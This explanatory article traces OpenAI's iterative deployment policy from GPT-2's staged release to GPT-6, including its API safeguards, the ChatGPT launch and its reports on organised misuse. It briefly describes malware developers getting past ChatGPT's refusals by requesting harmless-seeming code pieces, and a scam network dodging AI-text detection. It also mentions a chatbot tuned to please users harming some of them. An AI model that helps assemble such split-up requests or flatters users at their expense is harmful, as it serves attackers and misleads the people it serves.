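# OpenAI's Iterative Deployment: The Case for Releasing AI in Steps, and Its Record from GPT-2 to GPT-6

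## What does OpenAI mean by iterative deployment?

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successively stronger AI systems and using the lessons from each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models, has made it central to its account of how to build advanced AI. The company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its 2018 Charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under iterative deployment, it releases the weaker systems it builds on the way there. Critics say the policy sped up OpenAI's competitors, made racing normal and gave commercial launches a safety rationale.

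Two hypothetical laboratories have the same model, which writes passable but unreliable prose. The first laboratory opens it to a few thousand users, and some of them use it to advertise quack medicines, which nobody on the staff had foreseen. The laboratory closes those accounts, writes a rule and builds a filter, and both are in place when it releases its next, stronger model. The second laboratory keeps this model and the next one private, and releases nothing until it judges a system finished. This spares the public the early failures. But the first system outsiders can use is then the finished, more powerful one, and any misuse the staff failed to foresee will happen with that system.

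### The basic concepts

A developer can learn more from a release, and can reverse it, if it provides access to a model without handing over the model itself. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take that copy back. With an API (application programming interface), the model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders send it requests and receive its replies. The developer can therefore watch how people use the model and cut off their access. OpenAI has offered models this way since June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the controls it placed on API use, including reviews of what customers planned to build and limits on how much text they could process and how fast.

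Staged release means giving access to one model, or family of models, in steps, by model size, user group or feature. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). OpenAI first published only a much smaller version, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger sizes with partners who worked on AI and security. Iterative deployment concerns the succession of models, and a company could practise either without the other.

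Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not a public release follows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses red teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully so that they find its weaknesses before others do. It publishes a system card with the model to report its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that ties safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. It sets two levels, High, which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development.

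### Three claims about safety, and a fourth purpose

OpenAI's oldest argument for the policy is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," as it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023). Testers can check for the harms they have thought of, but they cannot predict everything that a large and varied public will try, whether useful or abusive. OpenAI's early safeguards for GPT-3 focused mainly on misleading political content, and the company then ran into the spam for dubious medical products mentioned above.

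The procedure that OpenAI described in 2022 begins before release, with risk analysis and red teaming. A small group of users then gets access, often in a private beta. The company pilots unfamiliar uses with a few customers, monitors how people use the model, and reviews incidents afterwards, so that lessons from a small launch can shape a larger one. This process requires OpenAI to see how people use the model and to act on what it sees, which is why the API matters so much to iterative deployment. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to do either. The argument leaves open how many users the process requires, and whether they have to be members of the public.

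OpenAI's second claim is that releasing AI in steps helps people outside the company adapt. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argues that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. OpenAI reasoned that powerful AI will speed up change and that people adjust better to change in increments. Between steps, they can try the systems, run into the drawbacks, adapt the economy and pass laws "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI distrusted forecasts because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan for a technology nobody has used. Two months later, it added that people who had used the tools themselves joined the debate about them more effectively. The claim depends on the pace of releases as well as their order, because society needs time to adapt after each release shows it what is coming.

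The third claim is that early release prevents a capability overhang, a gap between what AI systems can already do and what the public has seen or put to use. If a developer keeps improving its models in private, the gap grows, and the public meets several years of progress at once when that developer or a rival finally releases a model. Smaller, earlier releases spread the same progress out. OpenAI made a related point in 2023, writing that a slower takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger) is easier to make safe.

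OpenAI later used "overhang" with a different emphasis. Its *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defined the overhang as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries actually get from it. A release can close the gap between what a laboratory knows and what the public knows, but it cannot by itself make people use the technology. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) still described the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense".

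Another purpose of iterative deployment, which has little to do with caution, is to spread AI's benefits. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) lists the aim to "put the benefits of AI into people's hands" alongside learning about safety and misuse and giving society time. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly written that more use of AI would on the whole lead to good, and that wide access would spread power and bring in new ideas. The 2025 text includes this purpose under safety, which it defines as enabling AI's good effects by reducing the bad ones. Under that definition, a delay itself detracts from safety. Spreading the benefits also gives OpenAI a reason to release a model from which it expects to learn nothing.

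### The premise of continuous progress

All three safety claims assume that AI progress is continuous enough for today's system to be a guide to the next. OpenAI explained in March 2025 that it had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, a developer could only practice for that moment, and would treat weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, it argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

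This premise matters because a filter built for one model helps with its successor only if people misuse both in similar ways. Likewise, a school or legislature that has adjusted to one model is better prepared for the next only if the next is not wholly different. In the same document, OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, particularly where training methods change. In 2023 it had gone further, saying that AI that can speed up AI research might bring major changes surprisingly fast, and that even a transition that began slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. By OpenAI's own account, then, the premise is least secure where the stakes are highest. Some critics reject it altogether.

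### How the wording changed, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI's 2018 Charter does not mention releasing AI in steps. OpenAI instead expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It also feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions, and it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI cited the Charter's passage on publishing in February 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 as a precaution.

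By March 2022, OpenAI had changed its view of the purpose of release. It wrote that its approach "emphasizes continuous iteration" and that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. This claim was still limited to what a developer learns from running an API, and OpenAI made clear in a footnote that it was not recommending the same approach to every developer or for every system.

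*Planning for AGI and beyond* extended this idea to how the whole world should reach AGI. OpenAI now wanted to deploy weaker versions of the technology to have fewer "one shot to get it right" situations. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of what it called "continuous deployment" came to outweigh the benefits, for instance because deployment empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. In April 2023 OpenAI used the phrase "iterative deployment" and described gradual release to a "steadily broadening group of people". That December, its head of preparedness told the US Senate that much of what OpenAI understood came from iterative deployment (Mądry, 2023, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*).

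The March 2025 text made the practice a "principle" and supported it with the theory of continuous progress. It was also more specific about exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The text recast GPT-2 as an example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking and its "outsized caution". *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a blunter version, "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that GPT-2's gradual release had already followed the iterative approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

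In December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that iterative deployment had let "society and the technology" evolve together. He added that the policy had been controversial and had since become the industry standard.

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) presented "resilience" as an expansion of iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* explains resilience as the organisations and systems that let a society withstand AI-driven disruption and recover from it, and compares them to the seatbelts that came after the car. The company had called for an "AI resilience ecosystem" the previous November, modelled on the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. Altman's examples were countermeasures that work against any pathogen, in case AI makes new ones easier to create, and using AI to secure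 open-source software and critical infrastructure. Under the 2022 version of iterative deployment, OpenAI learned from misuse and repaired its own product. The expansion also requires other institutions to build defences, so a good part of the safety work passes to them.

Altman limited the claim in the same passage: "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy." OpenAI also had to make its systems safe and continue its research on technical alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. He expected periods when developers and governments would have to solve serious problems together before going further. He wrote that the worry over GPT-2 had been "misplaced" but had led the company to discover iterative deployment. The 2025 text, however, used GPT-2 to illustrate the opposite outlook. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*,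 noticed that the new principles also differ from 2018 in leaving out the promise to stop competing and assist a safer project. OpenAI left the Charter on its website, though, so the omission is not a formal withdrawal.

Two later statements changed the doctrine, one loosening it and the other tightening it. In July 2026, OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had "deployed iteratively" a model that only its own staff could use. Used this way, the term no longer implies a public release. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's summary of the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits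 on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

### The main models

The table lists the releases that matter most for judging the doctrine. Several are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before answering. The GPT-6 entries rely mainly on *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

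| Model | First release | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Small version first, larger ones in stages |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Through the API, at first in a private beta |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Chat service open to the public |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Followed more than six months of safety work |
| o1 | September 2024 | OpenAI's first reasoning model, initially as a preview |
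| o3 | April 2025 | Stronger reasoning model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Quick answers and longer reasoning in one system |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | First OpenAI model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Autumn 2026 | Update to the cheaper Sol line, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None (planned for October 2026) | OpenAI dropped it after it fell short of internal safety and alignment standards |
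| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry; Astra also High for AI self-improvement |

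## How did OpenAI move from withholding GPT-2 to releasing ChatGPT?

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. It released the weights in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 through an API to customers it had approved. In November 2022 it opened ChatGPT, which ran on a far stronger model than GPT-2, to almost anyone who signed up.

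### The announcement of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text. The text came from eight million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more. OpenAI estimated that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on well-covered subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

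OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, code for generating text with it and a technical paper. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It argued that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI also pointed to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of texts. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write reviews with a chosen star rating.

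OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work. By withholding the model, it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Still, the decision broke sharply with custom. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI had said at its founding in 2015 that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work".

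In the February announcement, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second-smallest model, and MIT Technology Review treated this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, describes February as the first stage of a process that the company had chosen.

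OpenAI took the final step on 5 November (Synced, 2019). It first listed the three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters; the table uses its later counts.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text, technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
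| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

### What OpenAI studied between releases

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others might publish something similar, and how people were using the smallest model. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as the second-smallest.

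Four institutions became formal partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions. Under the template agreement, partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and sent it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them. OpenAI could veto publication of this research on its own model, but only on safety grounds.

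Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. They had the model continue a real *New York Times* article and chose the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. In another result, published by OpenAI in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for the genuine ones.

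Kreps and McCain repeated the test without hand-picking stories, since hand-picking shows a model at its best. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. About 200 people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The combined ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the 355-million and 774-million models was statistically significant, but the difference between the 774-million model and the largest was not.

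Solaiman and colleagues report that readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible, which partly accounts for the high ratings. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. The study is limited because every story was generated from the same sentence and the researchers surveyed readers of one model after another instead of mixing them. It is better evidence about the small difference between the two largest models than about how GPT-2 would perform in a real disinformation campaign.

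OpenAI's simplest detector for GPT-2's output looked at which words and word pairs a text used. On an even mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time, it was 88% accurate for the smallest GPT-2 model and 74% for the largest. Accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when OpenAI restricted GPT-2 to the 40 most likely words at each point. Other researchers found that the same restriction made the text harder for people to recognize as machine-written.

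A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning another company's language model, was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. To see why, suppose 10,000 of a website's million posts are machine-written, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine-written posts. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in every six flagged posts are human-written. Fine-tuning GPT-2 also made its text harder to detect. In one test of a different detection method, accuracy fell from about 84% to 76% after OpenAI adapted GPT-2 to Amazon reviews.

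Middlebury researchers fine-tuned separate versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and each version produced propaganda that largely matched its ideology. An existing detector caught little of it. But the detector almost never flagged human writing, so an account would be suspicious if even one or two percent of its posts were flagged.

OpenAI also looked for people misusing the model. It watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, mostly without much technical understanding, and these discussions had faded by mid-May. They saw a few explicit plans for misuse but no malicious code in circulation. They could not rule out activity by criminal groups or states, which are much harder to observe. They also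 knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

By November, OpenAI knew that people believed GPT-2's text, that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors were not good enough, but it still released the largest version. It gave the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as one reason, and said that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other organisations had released larger models since August, but OpenAI continued with its plan partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

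### Was the danger exaggerated?

Many academics had objected from the first week. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the February announcement fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, VentureBeat reported. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, AI researcher Mark Riedl called withholding the model a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because it made the work look more important while preventing anyone from checking it. The digital-rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had given journalists access to the full model before researchers got any, and had published a list of risks without seriously assessing them.

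Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, so the best defence is publicity. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to deceive anyone. In OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about unicorns, the animals had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. The Cornell surveys later cast some doubt on this point, because many readers overlooked such errors. A reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected to the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

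In a live discussion on the programme *This Week in ML and AI*, reported by VentureBeat, Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that withholding GPT-2 harmed research by hurting the students and academics with the fewest resources. Anandkumar added that it would do little to stop malicious groups, who could rebuild the model from the published paper. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding it would cost about $50,000 for a month of rented computing, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. A government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay that, but many of the people trying to defend against it could not. Howard did not decide between the two sides, but still saw value in a delay of a few months, just as computer-security researchers who find a flaw warn those affected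 before publishing the details.

The partnerships only partly addressed the complaint about research. Four institutions got access under formal agreements, each of which took long negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues said the process would be hard to scale.

The critics were largely right about replication. An essay in Zeus News had predicted that any of dozens of laboratories could produce comparable work within a month or two. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented GROVER, a similar model for writing news. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had published a full-size model, because several had also chosen to be cautious. The GROVER researchers initially held back their larger versions, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish a replica after talking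 with other researchers. Students at Brown University then published one in August, partly to show that they could. OpenAI's decision therefore kept a comparable model from the public for about six months, largely because others followed its example.

### GPT-3 and the API

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 it opened an API instead. OpenAI said in its announcement that selling access would help pay for its research, and that few organizations other than large companies could afford to run such a big model. It also said an API was safer because it could admit users gradually and withdraw access if some use turned out to be harmful.

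In a report seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that they expected somebody to build a public API for producing synthetic text in bulk. They called this "a substantial threat" because easy tools make misuse possible for people without technical skill. They also suggested vetting outside researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. OpenAI's API was easy to use, as they had feared, but it also included a version of the vetting they had recommended.

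Developers who wanted to use GPT-3 joined a waiting list, and OpenAI admitted them to a private beta in batches. It then reviewed any product meant for the public, capped usage, and could close the accounts of customers who used the model for harassment, spam or other banned purposes. It soon had reason to do so, when GPT-3 was used for spam promoting dubious medical products.

OpenAI then shifted most of its checks from before customers used its models to during use. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible. On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Each change gave more people access based on what OpenAI had learned from the previous group, as iterative deployment intends,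 but also made the company more dependent on noticing abuse after it had started.

The API did not settle the 2019 dispute about research, because outsiders could send prompts to GPT-3 but could not examine its weights. An article in Tech Policy Press contrasted this with Meta's decision to let researchers download a comparable model.

### The launch of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, three weeks after it ended registration, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview". ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, an improved line of GPT-3 models. OpenAI had trained the model further on people's judgements of which replies were better, so that it would hold a conversation and refuse some harmful requests. In the launch announcement, OpenAI called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment and said that lessons from GPT-3 had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards.

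OpenAI's staff did not expect much of ChatGPT. Greg Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and that after using it the staff saw mainly flaws in GPT-3.5. OpenAI had about 200 people testing ChatGPT before the launch and had to pay them to use it. Brockman saw the release as a way to get the serving infrastructure working before GPT-4, which he expected to change the world. This is one executive's recollection nearly four years later, but the modest label and the lack of preparation for heavy traffic are consistent with it. After the launch, demand overwhelmed one system after another, including the login page.

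On 5 December Altman announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users. The much-repeated figure of 100 million monthly users by January 2023 was an estimate by the bank UBS, based on web-traffic data. OpenAI itself reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. In the 2026 interview, Brockman spoke of a billion users.

ChatGPT was a small step in capability but the largest step OpenAI had taken in access. Developers could already use related GPT-3.5 models through the API, and OpenAI was holding back GPT-4 for further work. OpenAI had admitted GPT-3's users in batches and reviewed each product before it reached the public. It opened ChatGPT to everyone at once, having misjudged how many people would use it. The launch fits iterative deployment as a policy about the order in which models are released. It fits less well with OpenAI's promise, four months later, of a "steadily broadening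 group of people", because OpenAI had not planned how fast the group would grow.

### Two readings of GPT-2

Once releases like ChatGPT's had become normal, OpenAI came to regard its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake. Its March 2025 safety document attributed the "outsized caution" of 2019 to a belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and co-wrote the main report on it, disputed the 2025 document within days. He wrote that the GPT-2 launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that nobody had based the decision on a theory of sudden progress.

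The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. In the February announcement, OpenAI raised concerns about spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a leap to AGI. VentureBeat reported at the time that Brundage and Amanda Askell, another OpenAI researcher, said OpenAI held back because it was not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad. OpenAI's later account has some basis, since the company openly treated GPT-2 as practice for more powerful models, but that does not show it expected those models to arrive suddenly.

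Calling the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment is too strong. OpenAI announced no stages in February, and the stages it later added covered four sizes of one model. It also could not reverse any step, because it was publishing the weights. Most of what it learned came from partners and its own tests, with only limited evidence from public use. But OpenAI did use findings about the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones, as it would in iterative deployment. That makes GPT-2 a forerunner of the approach, as Brundage also said, and not an example of its opposite, as the 2025 document presents it.

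Altman's judgement is harder to test. No serious harm from GPT-2 was found during the staged release, and *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) points out that by 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for around $20. However, the public did not have the full model for most of the nine months in which OpenAI searched for misuse, and OpenAI could not observe the groups most able to exploit it. Spammers did turn to OpenAI's models one generation later. Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, gave a more careful verdict, quoted by Willison, that people can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

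Brundage was more concerned about the standard of proof for later models than about GPT-2's reputation. Nolan quotes his objection that the 2025 document seemed to imply a developer needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it holds anything back, and should "otherwise, just keep shipping". GPT-2 does not support that rule. In February 2019 OpenAI did not know how convincing readers would find the model's text, how well detectors would work or how soon others would catch up. It answered all three questions before releasing the largest model.

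## What has OpenAI learned from how people use and misuse its models?

OpenAI learned from public use that people misuse language models for much more than propaganda, and that scammers and state operatives mostly use ChatGPT to speed up work they were already doing. It also learned that a chatbot tuned to please its users can harm some of them, a risk that researchers and OpenAI's own staff had raised before the harm became public. The other two lessons were largely new to the company.

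### What GPT-3's customers taught OpenAI

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers, it had prepared mainly for people using it to produce propaganda, and with Codex, its code-writing model, mainly for people writing malware. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, including medical spam and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common. It admitted that it had sometimes reacted slowly because it had no clear policy on that kind of misuse.

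Early on, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot with longer texts and found that the cap had hardly any effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger, but its later investigations suggest the opposite, as the Iranian case below shows.

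OpenAI also found that existing tests were poor guides to what went wrong in practice. Some academic benchmarks covered a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many different harms as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly used the model to write text. OpenAI built its own measures of toxic output, along with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) for content such as hate speech and self-harm. It used both to improve the training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's data less strictly because it first saw GPT-3 as a research artefact, not a product. This lesson fits iterative deployment best of those from 2022, because a weakness in one model changed how OpenAI made the next.

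The third lesson was that safety work could make models more appealing to customers. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow users' intentions as part of its research on long-term alignment, and developers "overwhelmingly" preferred the resulting InstructGPT models. Rate limits meant to curb spam also helped customers control their spending. OpenAI warned that safety and usefulness would not always coincide. Fully automated copywriting, for example, might suit the copywriter but fill the internet with bad information. OpenAI did not yet discuss whether users might prefer a model that was bad for them.

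Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the "hundreds" of cases and said its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered. It was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents during 2022. It began publishing regular threat reports in February 2024.

### How OpenAI finds organised misuse

OpenAI's threat reports describe groups of accounts that it has banned for hacking, fraud, covert propaganda or surveillance. The company finds them using human reviewers and automated tools, including its own models. A single prompt seldom reveals misuse, because almost everyone who asks for help translating a letter, fixing code or building a website has an innocent purpose. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns of behaviour, as it explained in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In one case, many Korean-language accounts were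 active in the same narrow range of hours, each working on a separate technical task, and their activity overlapped with a hacking campaign that a security company had already described.

Other companies also give OpenAI leads. A tip from WhatsApp led it to a Cambodian network running investment, romance and gambling scams, according to *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, helped OpenAI connect a new influence operation to people it had banned the year before. Some users reveal the misuse themselves. Scam workers in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

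OpenAI has shared few details about how it detects and stops misuse. In 2024 the security publication Dark Reading asked what exactly the company did to stop malicious users, and had received no reply when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. OpenAI's October 2025 report gave only "slightly more insight", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Some secrecy makes practical sense because attackers adapt. One scam network, for example, asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people had come to see as a sign of AI writing.

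By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks of all kinds. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. This latest count excludes fraud and hacking, so the lower number does not indicate a decline. Neither total measures how much misuse there is, because OpenAI can count only what it has found.

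The table shows the range of cases. The categories come from the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an influence operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

| Reported | Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | OpenAI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Russian-speaking malware developers | Writing and debugging pieces of code | No new capabilities |
| February 2026 | Fake dating agency for Indonesian men, probably run from Cambodia | Advertisements, chat messages, translation, office work | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time, on the scammers' own evidence |
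| June 2026 | Chinese campaign against data centres in the US | Short comments and images | No meaningful spread |
| August 2026 | Russian promotion of a supposed research institute in Israel | Social media posts | Small audiences, low Category 3 |
| October 2026 | Russian front organisation in Latin America | Reports to superiors | Category 5 |
| October 2026 | Iranian network of fake journalists | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Category 4 |

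### How much attackers gain

OpenAI's reports have repeatedly found that attackers add AI to methods they already use. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased any operation's audience. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of new hacking tactics or of "novel offensive capabilities" gained from its models.

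The malware case shows the limits of this finding. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developers asked for components that looked harmless individually, such as code for reading the login details stored in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that they could have found the same help in public sources. But a criminal who works faster or writes better English can attack more people without any new capability. OpenAI has good evidence that its models did not teach these attackers new methods, but much weaker evidence about how much more harm the models helped them do with existing ones.

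OpenAI found that some posts one propaganda operation generated with ChatGPT received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explains most of the difference. The fake dating agency likewise seems to have owed much of its success to targeted advertisements.

OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, appeared on 8 October 2026 and includes the most far-reaching operation the company had yet found. Russian operatives ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. In internal reports, the operatives claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet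 reported that one school held such an event. After a Polish news report, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

That reaction accounts for the Category 5 rating, the first OpenAI had given. The rating is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI warned that the operatives had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. It concluded that both operations in its report "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", though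 AI made some of the work easier.

Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, considered the Iranians' use of AI more important. They invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. The same operators generated batches of social media comments, which drew little response and which OpenAI rated Category 2. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI has seen that operations that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts, though in 2022 it had suspected that short posts were the greater risk.

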